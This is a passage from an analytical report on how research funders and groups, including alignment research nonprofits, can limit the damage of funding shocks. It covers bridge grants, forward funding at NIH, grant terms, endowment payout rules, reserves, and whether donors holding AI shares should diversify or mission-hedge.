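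Visas complicate the choice of whom to bridge. Foreign-born staff were about half as likely as US-born staff to leave US employment because of a funding gap. But nearly all of those who did left the country, compared with about 30% of the US-born. Bridging foreign researchers may therefore prevent fewer departures from US employment, but those departures would probably be harder to reverse.

Approved renewals are the easiest case for bridge funding, because the new money is almost certain to come. More than one in five successful renewals between 2005 and 2018 arrived over 30 days late, so universities can expect these gaps and could promise to cover them before staff start looking for other jobs.

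In other cases a funder has to choose between speed and accuracy. Suppose that 100 people lose their funding and ten of them would leave. Paying everyone $30,000 immediately costs $3 million and keeps all ten, at $300,000 each. Alternatively, the funder could spend two months identifying the 30 people most at risk of leaving, who include nine of the ten. If four of the nine have already left by then, the funder pays the other 26 people a total of $780,000 and keeps five, at $156,000 each. Selecting people this way roughly halves the cost per person kept, but also halves the number kept. A simple rule like the one Soros used makes sense when people have only a few weeks of savings, and careful selection makes more sense when they have six months.

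### Bridges to nowhere

Bridge funding may only postpone a researcher's departure if no new grant follows, and many gaps last much longer than three months. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* (Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) covers investigators in clinical departments who had NIH funding in both 2011 and 2021. Among those who went at least one fiscal year without NIH money in between, each person's longest gap averaged two to three years. The sample leaves out everyone who lost NIH funding and had not regained it by 2021. Some of the gaps may have been harmless, because the investigator had foundation money or had chosen to spend more time with patients.

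Gillen and colleagues suggest that even a one-year bridge could shorten or prevent gaps, but it would be expensive. Only 37% of the investigators with a gap had one that lasted a single year, so a one-year bridge would have run out too early for the rest. If *C* is the cost of the bridge, *q* is the chance that new money arrives in time, and *d* is the share of people who would otherwise leave, the cost per departure prevented is *C* / (*q* × *d*). With a *C* of $120,000, a *q* of 0.37 and a *d* of one third, that comes to about $970,000. Giving a three-month bridge to everyone in a lab with a late renewal would cost only slightly more per departure prevented.

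The calculation is too pessimistic if the bridge improves the odds, for example by letting a lab collect the data that reviewers asked for. Soros's grants came with no guarantee of later funding either. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros regarded his foundation as a stop-gap until other donors took over, and that he was cutting it back after about three years. Many recipients nevertheless seem to have found their own way to stay in science.

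Nobody knows at the start whether a gap will last three months or three years. A funder can deal with this by paying in stages, with a short first payment for everyone eligible and a longer one only for people whose applications have scored well. Funders should also tell researchers honestly what their chances are, because a postdoc who spends a year on bridge funding that doesn't lead to further support has one year less to start another career.

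### Savings and insiders

Another objection is that groups will save less if they expect a rescue. This is a good reason to limit bridge funding to shocks that a group could not have prevented, such as a late government payment or a donor's bankruptcy, and to require institutions to contribute, as the Society for Pediatric Research does. It is a weaker reason to refuse help to a technician or postdoc, who has no say in how much the lab saves. At Brigham, applications for bridge grants ranged from 11 to 26 a year with no significant trend, even though the hospital advertised the grants and its faculty grew. This is mild evidence that a modest scheme does not create growing dependence, though a scheme large enough to replace whole grants might.

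Bridge funding also favours people who are already in the field. The Soviet three-paper rule was quick to apply, but scientists near the cut-off had first published about 17 years earlier on average. Staff who choose recipients without an open application, as they do for the R56, may also favour researchers they already know of. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that the greatest need is among established researchers' junior staff, although the usual argument for favouring established researchers is that they have know-how a field cannot quickly replace.

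Paying the leader is not a reliable way to help those juniors. Ganguli could not identify who shared the Soviet team grants, so the draft's estimates are for likely members, mostly young co-authors of the leaders. They were 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing from 1994 to 1997 than similar co-authors of other scientists, but the difference from 1998 to 2002 was not significant.

Prospective researchers are even harder to reach with bridge funding. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Norman E. Alexander Family M Foundation Forum on Science and Foreign Policy* in early 2026, the Harvard biologist Mandë Holford said that graduate schools had withdrawn offers to students in 2025 because they did not know what funding to expect, and that not everyone could afford to wait another year. A scheme that pays only existing staff does not help these students. A funder could set aside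 part of its bridge money to fund offers that a university or research group would otherwise have to withdraw.

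## Which grant terms limit the damage when a funder stops paying?

Bridge funding covers a gap that has already opened, whereas the terms of the original grant determine in advance who will bear the loss if the money stops. That may be the funder, the grantee, the grantee's staff or future applicants. Terms can't create money, so protecting one of these groups usually shifts some of the loss to another.

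### A long promise and a full payment

The length of a grant determines how soon a funder can stop paying without breaking a promise. If a shock comes at a random moment, a group on a five-year grant has on average two and a half years left, compared with six months for a group on a one-year grant. Babina and colleagues found that researchers with a recent award could keep working until their programme's budget recovered. Longer grants shift the risk to the funder, which has to keep paying even if its income falls or the research disappoints.

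A promise of several years' funding protects a lab only if it is binding. Before 2025, NIH typically approved a project for four or five years but committed the money 12 months at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), NIH has "no legal obligation" to pay for anything beyond the current 12 months. Each further year depends on satisfactory progress, available funds and "the continued best interests of the Federal government". In the past, NIH paid for every year of most projects, so labs could hire as if the money were certain, but they bore the risk that the policy would change.

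Forward funding removes much of the risk of losing money partway through a project by committing the whole cost in the first year. According to R&D World, work can continue if the government shuts down halfway through a project because it doesn't depend on an annual renewal. Committing the money up front leaves less for future applicants, at least for a while.

### The price of switching to forward funding

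Suppose a funder has 100 units a year and supports 100 five-year grants that each cost one unit a year. Every year 20 grants end and 20 begin. The funder then decides to pay all five units of each new grant at the start. In the first year, 80 units still go to older grants, so the funder can afford only four new ones with the remaining 20.

| Year | Owed to older grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
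|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 72 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 88 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 96 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The funder starts 40 fewer grants in the first four years than it would under yearly payment. Each would have lasted five years, so the field loses 200 grant-years of research, and the number of running grants doesn't return to 100 until year nine. The switch itself causes a funding shock for people who need a grant in those years.

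In return, grantees eventually hold 200 units of prepaid money at the end of every year. If the funder then stops paying, 80 grants keep running the next year, followed by 60, 40 and 20. These add up to the 200 grant-years that the field gave up. With yearly payment, all 100 grants would have stopped at once. Forward funding therefore doesn't increase the total amount of research, even if the funder stops paying, but the slower decline gives people time to find other money and keeps more teams together than a sudden stop would.

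A temporary stop works the same way. If the funder pays nothing for one year, yearly payment leaves all 100 grants without money that year. Under forward funding, 80 continue and 20 never start, so the field is 20 grants short for five years. The total loss is 100 grant-years in both cases, but under forward funding the field never loses more than a fifth of its support at once. Forward funding also softens smaller cuts. After a 20% cut, a funder that pays yearly and keeps its promises can't start any new grants, while one that has fully switched to forward funding can start 16.

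A donor with a windfall could avoid the dip in the table by starting 20 prepaid grants every year from the beginning. This would take 80 extra units in the first year, then 60, 40 and 20, for a total of 200. It is much easier for donors whose wealth is growing than for an agency with a flat budget.

### What NIH's switch has shown so far

NIH made the change with a nearly flat budget. In June 2025 it announced that it would award half of its remaining funds for the fiscal year up front, according to Roll Call's *Budget maneuvers expected to reduce NIH funding opportunities* (2025). The reason it gave, quoted in AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*, was its own flexibility rather than protection for researchers. Old projects would no longer tie up large parts of each year's budget.

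R&D World cites an estimate by Jeremy Berg, a former director of NIGMS, that a 50% share of forward funding could reduce the number of grants from about 10,000 to 6,200. It describes these as active grants, but the numbers fit the new awards made in one year. If half the money pays for one year of a four-year grant and the other half pays for all four years, the number of new grants is

10,000 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 6,250.

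AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that NIH paid in full up front for 10% of the research project grants it awarded by competition in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. About half of the grants paid up front were exploratory grants that last at most two years, so paying them in full costs relatively little extra.

Even so, the switch helped lower the success rate for research project grants from 19% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the fall came from fewer awards. Applications rose by 13%, but if they had stayed level, the same number of awards would have meant a success rate of about 14.7%.

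In fiscal year 2026, NIH made 15,680 competitive awards of all kinds, only 2% fewer than in 2024, although it still paid for many grants up front. This recovery is consistent with the table, because the squeeze eases as older obligations expire. Congress also helped by capping NIH's forward funding in 2026 at its 2025 level. The total number of grants, including yearly continuations, kept falling, from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. Some of that decline may be bookkeeping, because a grant that NIH pays in full up front no longer appears as a new award every year.

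Researchers have gained less security from up-front funding than the name suggests. By April 2026, the US health department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Between 2012 and January 2025, NIH stopped fewer than six grants midstream, according to a dissenting opinion by Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. A federal award is evidently less secure than cash in a university's bank account, because the government can try to cancel whatever remains. But it has to terminate a prepaid grant openly instead of declining to continue it, which gives the university a clearer decision to challenge. A private donation that has already reached a nonprofit's account is even harder to take back.

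When political officials review grants, the number of funding decisions each grant requires becomes important. In August 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to have senior political officials review discretionary grants. A rule proposed in May 2026 would require these reviews for all discretionary grants, but Congress delayed it until mid-December, according to Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026). If the officials also reviewed yearly continuations, a five-year grant paid annually could face five reviews, and a prepaid grant only one.

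Forward funding may also make the agency's budget easier to cut, a concern that Roll Call raised in 2025. In the example above, a funder that pays yearly needs 80 units next year to keep its promises, and a legislature that gives it less will stop projects already running. Once the funder has switched to forward funding, it owes nothing on existing grants, so the legislature can cut its budget without breaking a promise. This makes existing grantees safer, but future applicants lose the protection that those promises gave the budget.

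The president's request for fiscal year 2027 would have NIH pay for all competing research project grants in full. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* appeared in November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December. The Senate's draft bills do not block the proposed rule on political review.

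### Resolution's conditional $52 million

Private funders can write more flexible terms. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the organisation's largest AI safety grant to date. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million is conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". (Compute is the processing power for running AI models and experiments.)

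The base, about two-thirds of the total, leaves Coefficient Giving with the risk that the new organisation disappoints. The conditional part leaves Resolution with the risk that it can't hire the people it wants. This division is sensible because Resolution has more control over its hiring than its donor does. The announced condition also doesn't depend on the donor's wealth. If AI companies crashed and laid off researchers, Resolution would probably find hiring easier and be more likely to qualify for the $52 million. The term would then be countercyclical, provided the donor could still pay.

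Neither party's announcement gives the grant's length or payment schedule, which matter as much as the split. Suppose the base covers three years at $36 million a year, and Coefficient Giving has to stop paying after the first. Resolution would still have $72 million if it had received the whole base at the start, but it would lose that money if the grant were paid annually.

Resolution would need a large rescue if Coefficient Giving stopped paying, because Coefficient Giving is its sole funder for now. Resolution plans to raise money from others once it has results. It pays salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, so another funder would have to match them or accept that some staff would leave. Its base funding also includes a small budget for grants to other groups, which could also lose money.

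Coefficient Giving has made shorter commitments elsewhere. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Two years is short compared with an R01, but Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, so a two-year grant could cover much of the period it considers most important.

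### Warning, tapering and timing

A notice period requires the funder to warn a grantee some months before it stops paying. How much notice is enough depends on how fast other money can arrive. NIH money can take more than a year. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, and approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute on AI safety within 12 days of the first conversation. Three months' notice might be enough for an alignment nonprofit with a strong case and a fast alternative funder, but it would do little for a biomedical lab.

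Giving notice without money can also prompt the departures it is meant to prevent. A tapering final grant avoids some of them. Suppose a funder will spend 12 more units on a group that costs one unit a month. It can pay in full for 12 months, or in full for six months and then at half the rate for another 12. The taper gives the group 18 months to find a new funder, but after six months the group must cover half its costs from elsewhere or let people go. Full payment is better if a new funder is likely to arrive within the year and needs the whole team. A taper suits a group that will probably have to shrink anyway, because it can choose whom to keep and give the others time to find work.

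Staggered end dates cost the funder almost nothing. A group with four equal four-year grants, one ending each year, loses a quarter of its income in a year when no funder renews anything. If all four grants end together, the group loses all its income if they end that year and none otherwise. The average loss is the same, but a group can usually survive losing a quarter of its income. Staggering spreads the risk over time without moving it to anyone else, and it doesn't help if one funder provides all four grants and cancels them at once.

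It also requires a group to hold several grants, which funders may not want. NIH has proposed capping the research project support an investigator can hold at once (*What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026). The National Cancer Institute's 2025 funding policy already favoured investigators with fewer than three active NIH awards. Such rules can spread money among more labs but may leave fewer labs with the second grant that protected staff so well in Tham's study.

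A no-cost extension gives a grantee more time to spend its remaining grant money, without adding any. If a lab has $60,000 left when its grant ends and costs $20,000 a month to run, an extension keeps it open for another three months. Extensions are most useful after a delay that prevented hiring or stopped experiments, because the lab then has unspent money. A lab that kept paying idle staff through the delay may have no money left to spend during an extension.

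### Paying people instead of projects

Most grants pay for a particular project, but a grant to a person lets the researcher change topic and sometimes take the money to another employer. If the money is already secure, the grant can continue after a project is cancelled or an institute closes. The employer takes on more risk, because a researcher who leaves with the money may weaken the team that stays.

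The $500 grants that helped keep Soviet scientists in research were not tied to a project. But Ganguli's study compared a personal grant with no grant, so it can't show whether the same money would have helped less as project funding.

Who receives a personal award affects attrition more than how generous the award is. Late renewals mostly push out junior staff, so a long award to a lab's leader may protect someone who would have stayed anyway, while technicians and postdocs would still depend on the leader's decisions. A portable two-year fellowship for a postdoc protects someone who is more likely to leave. If the funder itself fails, however, the fellowship protects the postdoc only if the funder has paid in advance or someone else has promised to take over the payments.

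### Britain's guarantee for Horizon Europe grants

The British government made such a promise on a large scale. After Britain left the European Union, its researchers could still compete for grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. But Britain and the EU took several years to agree on the terms of British participation, and in the meantime researchers could win a grant and be unable to receive it. The government guaranteed to pay these winners through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), its main research funding agency.

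The process was simple because the EU had already reviewed the science. The University of York's *UK guarantee scheme* explains that an institution needed notice that the EU intended to fund it, and that UKRI then checked only eligibility and the budget. UKRI's *Horizon Europe Guarantee fund awards £1bn in grants* (2023) reports that the total awarded reached £1 billion on 4 April 2023.

By 1 April 2026, UKRI had verified 4,427 applications and offered 4,386 grants worth £2.2 billion.

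| Type of grant | Offers | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative projects | 2,768 | £1,139.5 million | £0.41 million |
| European Research Council, for projects led by exceptional researchers | 537 | £819.8 million | £1.53 million |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie, for researchers' international mobility | 1,081 | £243.6 million | £0.23 million |
| Total | 4,386 | £2,202.9 million | £0.50 million |

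Offers went to 99% of verified applications, so a researcher who had won an EU grant could be almost sure of the money. That gives a worried postdoc much more assurance than an emergency fund that requires a new competition. However, the figures measure only take-up, not how many researchers would have left Britain or quit without the guarantee.

The guarantee replaced the money but not all the benefits of EU membership of the programme. British institutions could take part in joint projects, but another partner had to take over as formal coordinator. UKRI also pays its grants at regular intervals over the life of each project, so researchers now relied on UKRI instead of the EU to keep paying.

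The British government was a good guarantor because it had its own budget, which the dispute with the EU did not reduce. A guarantee moves risk to a third party, so it is worth little if that party would fail at the same time as the original funder. Two donors who hold shares in the same AI company could guarantee each other's grants and both be unable to pay after a crash. A government, or a foundation with its wealth in other assets, would be a better guarantor.

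### When creditors want the money back

Paying a grant in advance protects the grantee from cancellation but may increase the sum that creditors can demand if the donor goes bankrupt, as some FTX grantees feared. Suppose a donor promises $500,000 over five years and fails after one. A grantee paid yearly has received and spent $100,000. A grantee paid up front has received $500,000 and, if it spent at the same rate, still has $400,000. In the worst case, each must return everything it received, but each has to find only the $100,000 it has spent. A grantee that used the full payment to hire faster could face a much larger shortfall.

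A grant agreement can limit this danger by requiring the grantee to keep unspent money in a separate account. The agreement can't do much about the claim itself, because the donor's creditors never agreed to its terms. A donor's promise to cover the grantee's legal costs also helps little once the donor is bankrupt. The same promise from another funder with independent assets could work, and would shift the risk from a small nonprofit to a funder better able to bear it.

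### Protecting work that should end

All of these protections make it harder to stop bad research. Suppose a funder prepays 20 five-year grants for 100 units, and after two years four of the projects are clearly not worth continuing. The 12 units prepaid for the last three years of those projects could have funded other work. The problem may be worse in alignment research, where a new generation of AI models can make a method obsolete halfway through a grant. A funder that has paid in advance also has less money for a new idea or an emergency.

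Some of that loss is avoidable. The funder can let a team move to a better topic without applying again, though this gives the funder less control over what it pays for. It can also reserve the right to stop a project for scientific reasons, while paying the project's staff for six more months. Ending the four projects this way would cost two units instead of 12, if the grantees return the rest of the money.

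It is hard to write a term that lets a funder stop poor work but not escape a promise it can no longer afford. A funder that is short of money will be tempted to find faults in the research. To guard against this, the agreement could list narrow grounds for stopping payment and leave the decision to outside reviewers. NIH's condition about the best interests of the government is broad enough to cover almost any reason, including a change of president.

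## Should funders and research groups hold reserves, diversify or spend now?

Good grant terms do little to protect research if the funder has no money to honour them. A reserve is money that a funder or research group saves in good years to pay for research in bad ones. It supports no research until its holder spends it, and some donors think alignment research needs the money now.

### A payout rule in a crash

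University endowments, the investment funds that help pay for universities, have used payout rules for decades. About three-quarters of them report a moving-average rule, according to survey figures that Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) cite in *Endowment Spending Rules*. Such a rule pays out a fixed share of the fund's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the formula is

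payout(*t*) = *r* × [*W*(*t*) + *W*(*t* − 1) + *W*(*t* − 2)] / 3

where *W*(*t*) is the fund's value at the start of year *t* and *r* is the payout rate, often 5%.

A fund's average value over recent years lags behind its market value, so a payout rule based on that average releases a smaller share of the fund in good years and a larger share after a loss. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a fund that grows by $10 million a year from $70 million to $100 million and then loses $20 million. It pays out about 4.5% of its current value while it is growing and 5.6% the year after the loss.

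An 80% crash is a much harder test. Suppose donors have held 1,200 units of AI shares for several years and give away 5%, or 60 units, a year. The shares lose 80% of their value and then earn 5% a year. The table compares their giving under two payout rules, with and without a cash reserve. To build the reserve, the donors sold 96 units of shares, 8% of their wealth, before the crash. They use it to top up their giving to about 60 units a year until it runs out.

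| Year | 5% of current value | 5% of three-year average | 5% of current value, plus reserve | 5% of three-year average, plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 12 | 44 | 59 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 27 | 59 | 60 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 52 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The moving average turns a sudden stop into a two-year decline, which gives some groups enough time to find other money. But the donors have to sell shares at crash prices to fund it, so they end up slightly poorer than if they had cut at once. The reserve protects far more research while it lasts, but neither method can make up for a fortune that never recovers.

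Some of the largest endowments adjust their spending more slowly. Yale pays out 80% of the previous year's spending plus 20% of what its long-term payout rate would give, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring inflation, the donors in the example would pay 60, 50, 42 and 35 units in the first four years under this rule, and run out of money in the ninth. A donor who thinks the next nine years will decide how AI turns out might accept that, but a university that expects to exist for centuries couldn't.

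### What companies and universities did with their savings

Companies seem to use savings to protect research. Research is expensive to stop and restart, and young companies often pay for it by selling new shares, which investors buy eagerly in a boom and refuse in a slump. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, studied the boom and bust in share issues from 1998 to 2002 and estimated that young companies used cash to reduce the volatility of their research spending by about 75%. With that much smoothing, a swing in outside finance that would otherwise have changed a company's research budget by 40% would have changed it by 10%.

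Companies with easier access to finance kept research steady without large cash holdings, which fits the French evidence that credit determines who can afford to do research in a slump. *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?* (Brown and Petersen, 2014), a follow-up on the financial crisis, found that companies again drew on cash to protect research. It found that companies used cash to protect spending on buildings and equipment only when the sample also included companies that did no research.

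Universities behaved very differently. In their published study, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), led by a different Brown, found that endowments cut payouts below the level set by their own rules after losses but did not raise them above that level after gains. The figures below come from a 2012 draft of the study, which covers about 200 American doctoral universities.

The draft measures the size of a shock as

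shock = investment return × (endowment / university's yearly costs).

If a university's endowment is twice its yearly budget and loses 5%, the loss equals 10% of that budget. Brown and colleagues knew the exact payout rules for 69 endowments. After a loss of that size, these endowments paid out about half a percentage point less of their value than their rules required. A typical payout is about 5% of an endowment's value, so universities withheld roughly a tenth of the payout when they needed the money.

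The comparison is between universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, so a general recession can't explain the result. State laws once restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but accounting for those laws barely changed the result. There was also no consistent evidence that endowments paid out more when government funding fell. A university with a large endowment therefore may not use it to support its labs when federal grants stop.

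A loss equal to 10% of a university's budget reduced the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty by 2.9% in the same year and another 6.1% in the next, compared with similar universities that had smaller losses. The numbers of secretaries and maintenance workers fell similarly, while the number of administrators did not change significantly.

Brown and colleagues suspect that university leaders value a large endowment for its own sake. All the extra cuts came from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. A president in that position who followed the rule might have to report that the endowment had shrunk during their term. A young company's managers have less reason to protect their cash, because a company that stops its research may soon have nothing to sell.

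### Fixing the release rule in advance

Private donors could hoard too. After a crash, a foundation's investment managers may argue that shares are cheap and that selling would lock in the loss. Its grantmakers may want to wait until they know how long the crisis will last. Both arguments are reasonable, but a foundation that follows them will pay out only after the researchers have left.

A written rule helps only if the people who wrote it can't change it when it is most needed. *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance* (Brown and Tiu, 2013) covers more than 800 endowments from 2003 to 2011. Half of them revised their spending rules at least once, and about a quarter did so in an average year. A donor who wants a firmer commitment could give the reserve to independent trustees whose pay and reputation don't depend on how much is left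 in it.

Funders should release reserve money when research funding falls, because the reserve itself may keep its value while the field loses income. Under one possible rule, if confirmed grants to alignment groups fall more than 25% below their three-year average, the reserve covers half of the shortfall until the money runs out. If the average is 100 units and confirmed grants fall to 52, a reserve of 96 would pay 24 a year and keep the field's funding at 76 for four years. It could instead cover the whole shortfall for two years. Covering the whole shortfall keeps more teams together if funding soon returns, while covering half gives people more time to leave in an orderly way if it doesn't.

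Any fixed trigger will miss some shocks. After a clawback, for example, grants may look normal while groups are losing money they have already received. The trustees could have discretion over a small part of the reserve. A closing date, after which they must spend whatever is left, would remove the temptation to build a permanent institution.

### Who should hold the money?

A research group with its own reserve can spend it the day funding stops, without applying to anyone. But separate reserves tie up a lot of money. Suppose 20 groups each cost one unit a year to run, and each has a 10% chance of losing a year's funding. To cover that risk separately, each group must save one unit, or 20 in total. If the losses are independent, a shared fund of five units would be enough about 99% of the time. If all 20 groups depend on the same donors and lose their funding together, five units would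 cover only a quarter of the loss.

Pooling reserves therefore works well when individual funders withdraw but poorly in a general crash, when the pool has to be much larger. A pool also needs staff who can pay quickly. If it invests in AI shares, it will shrink along with the donors' wealth.

A funder can hold the reserve itself and send the money where the need is greatest, but its grantees then depend on it for both their regular grants and their emergency money. If the funder goes bankrupt, its creditors will take the reserve as well. Money that has already reached a grantee is usually safer, but not always, as the FTX case showed. Commenters on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about sudden wealth in effective altruism, recall that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative voluntarily returned FTX money and that Effective Ventures, a charity, repaid some in a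 settlement.

Some donors dislike giving to groups that save. One commenter would be "furious" to learn that a charity was investing donations for years instead of spending them. That objection is fair if the charity raises money for urgent work and quietly builds an endowment. It is much weaker against six or twelve months of runway, especially if the charity tells donors what the money is for. Another commenter suggests longer runways for groups whose work could hurt the AI companies in which their donors hold shares, because a group that could survive losing a donor can criticise that donor's company more freely.

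Funders and research groups could size their reserves by how long each must last. A group needs enough of its own money to last until someone else can pay, and a shared fund or a donor with independent wealth can cover the longer gap.

### Selling AI shares before a crash

A donor who diversifies moves wealth into assets that are unlikely to fall in value together. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, argues in *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk* that many donors take too much risk with their wealth and too little with their grants. They keep their wealth in one company's shares but give only to charities with the strongest evidence. If AI companies crash, most of these donors will lose money at once, and only those who have diversified will still have money to give when a dollar does the most good.

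Holding shares in a single company is risky even when the market does well. Lewars cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of around 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most earned less over their lifetime than one-month government bills, and the most common outcome was a total loss. Just 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. In July 2026, semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value.

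In the earlier example of a field that spends 100 units, donors with AI shares supply 60, and an 80% crash leaves the field with 52. If *s* is the share of their wealth that these donors first move into assets that hold their value, the field is left with

40 + 60 × [*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)] = 52 + 48*s*.

Moving half of the wealth gives 76 units, and each additional tenth moved adds about five. Unlike the small cash reserve, this protection doesn't run out after two years.

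The main cost of selling shares is forgone growth. Anthropic was worth almost four times as much at its listing in November 2026 as it was in February. Suppose a donor held shares worth 100 units in February and could have sold half for cash that kept a constant value.

| | Kept all the shares | Sold half in February | Sold half at the listing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing price | 395 | 247 | 395 |
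| After an 80% fall from that price | 79 | 89 | 237 |

A donor who sold in February would now have over a third less wealth than one who never sold, and would be only slightly ahead even after a crash. This explains why staff are reluctant to sell. When Anthropic employees could sell some of their shares in April, they kept so many that buyers couldn't get the amounts they wanted. But there is now far more to lose, as the last column shows.

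Whether holding AI shares is still worth it depends on how much more growth a donor expects. Suppose that every doubling of the field's budget is equally valuable, so that money matters more when there is less of it. Suppose also that AI shares have a 10% chance of falling 80% and otherwise grow by a fixed percentage. Keeping all the shares is then better for the field than moving half into cash only if that growth exceeds 15%. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included the years it takes to replace people who leave after a crash.

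Many donors can't sell their shares yet because of the lock-up that follows a listing, and some staff may sell only in certain windows or on schedules they set in advance. These donors can still arrange to sell in several batches, starting as soon as the rules allow, so that the proceeds don't depend on one day's price.

Tax is another obstacle to diversifying. An American who sells shares that have risen greatly usually owes tax on the gain, while a charity that receives the shares and sells them usually does not. Someone who intends to give the money away can therefore donate the shares and ask the charity to sell them, but the money stays undiversified until the charity does. Employers' matching schemes also encourage donating shares. According to comments on Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anthropic's three-to-one match for early employees covered up to half of their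 shares. An employee with that match can get far more money to charity by donating shares than by selling them first.

### The argument for keeping the shares

A funder that uses mission hedging might do the opposite. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) gives the first formal model of the idea, and the 2017 draft works through it in detail. A foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the foundation faces a bigger problem, but its shares are probably worth more too. Similarly, an alignment funder could hold AI shares, because rapid AI progress might raise both the share price and the need for research.

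In the model, a foundation chooses its investments before it knows how bad the problem will become. It then spends everything on reducing the harm. If *V* is the value of one more unit of money to the foundation, and *D* is the return on AI shares minus the return on a safe asset, the benefit of moving a little money into AI shares is

average(*V*) × average(*D*) + covariance(*V*, *D*).

The first term is the higher average return, which is the ordinary reason to invest. The covariance is positive if the shares do well when money is especially useful, which requires that each extra unit of spending does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives the example of an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, and so helps more people when more people smoke.

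The hedging argument weakens if everyone else owns the same shares. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. 100 units of AI shares become 150 if progress is fast and 50 if it is slow. 100 units of safe assets stay at 100 in both cases. The average return is the same, so the choice between them depends only on how useful money is in each case.

| Who else funds the field | Value of a unit if progress is fast | Value of a unit if progress is slow | Average result with AI shares | Average result with safe assets |
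|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly donors without AI shares | 3 | 1 | 250 | 200 |
| Mostly donors with AI shares | 1 | 2 | 125 | 150 |

In the first row, faster progress makes research more urgent, so the hedge is worthwhile. In the second, faster progress also makes the other donors so rich that the field has plenty of money, while slow progress leaves the field short. The numbers are invented, but alignment research has probably moved closer to the second row as more of its donors have grown rich from AI.

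*When to diversify?*, a forum post written after the collapse of FTX, reaches a similar conclusion with rough estimates. It treats the covariance as an extra return, equal to

correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of money's usefulness.

If the shares' volatility is 40% a year, the volatility of money's usefulness is 20% and the correlation is 0.3, the extra return is 2.4% a year. If the correlation is −0.3, the donor loses 2.4% a year. According to the post, the largest effects are probably negative and come from investments that other donors already hold, though a donor who cares only about AI risk might still keep about 20% of a portfolio in AI shares. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* also lists AI safety among the most promising uses, but warns that a donor who hedges this way gives up the flexibility to switch causes.

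The hedge also depends on how closely AI shares follow AI progress. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses data up to 2022, found a correlation of only 0.17 between semiconductor shares and AI performance on standard tests. The correlation for the American stock market as a whole was almost as high, at 0.15. Across 66 industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged about 0.2, and fell nearly to zero after subtracting the overall market. In most of the cases tested, a diversified portfolio with some borrowing beat the hedge.

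Those data predate the listing of a large company that works almost entirely on AI, so Anthropic's shares may track AI progress more closely. But the shares will also react to competitors, regulation and investors' moods, so the hedge could lose money even while AI advances quickly.

Even shares that correlate perfectly with AI progress might be a poor hedge, because rapid progress could make money less useful. If powerful AI arrives before researchers can spend the gains, or too soon for alignment work to have any hope of succeeding, a donor would rather have money when progress is slow. The shares also can't help in an emergency if a lock-up prevents the donor from selling them.

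Mission hedging therefore makes most sense for a donor who supports only alignment research, can sell quickly, and expects other donors to be short of money when AI advances fast. Few people with large holdings in AI companies meet all these conditions. A research group that tests AI companies has a further reason to keep its savings out of their shares, since it would otherwise profit when a company it criticises does well.

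### Before the wave or after it

Anschell argues that money may achieve more now than after Anthropic's founders and staff start giving on a large scale. He guesses that if a cause receives twice as much funding, the best remaining project may be only half as cost-effective. Early money can also pay to start the groups and train the people that later donors will want to fund. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, research that starts in 2030 may come too late.

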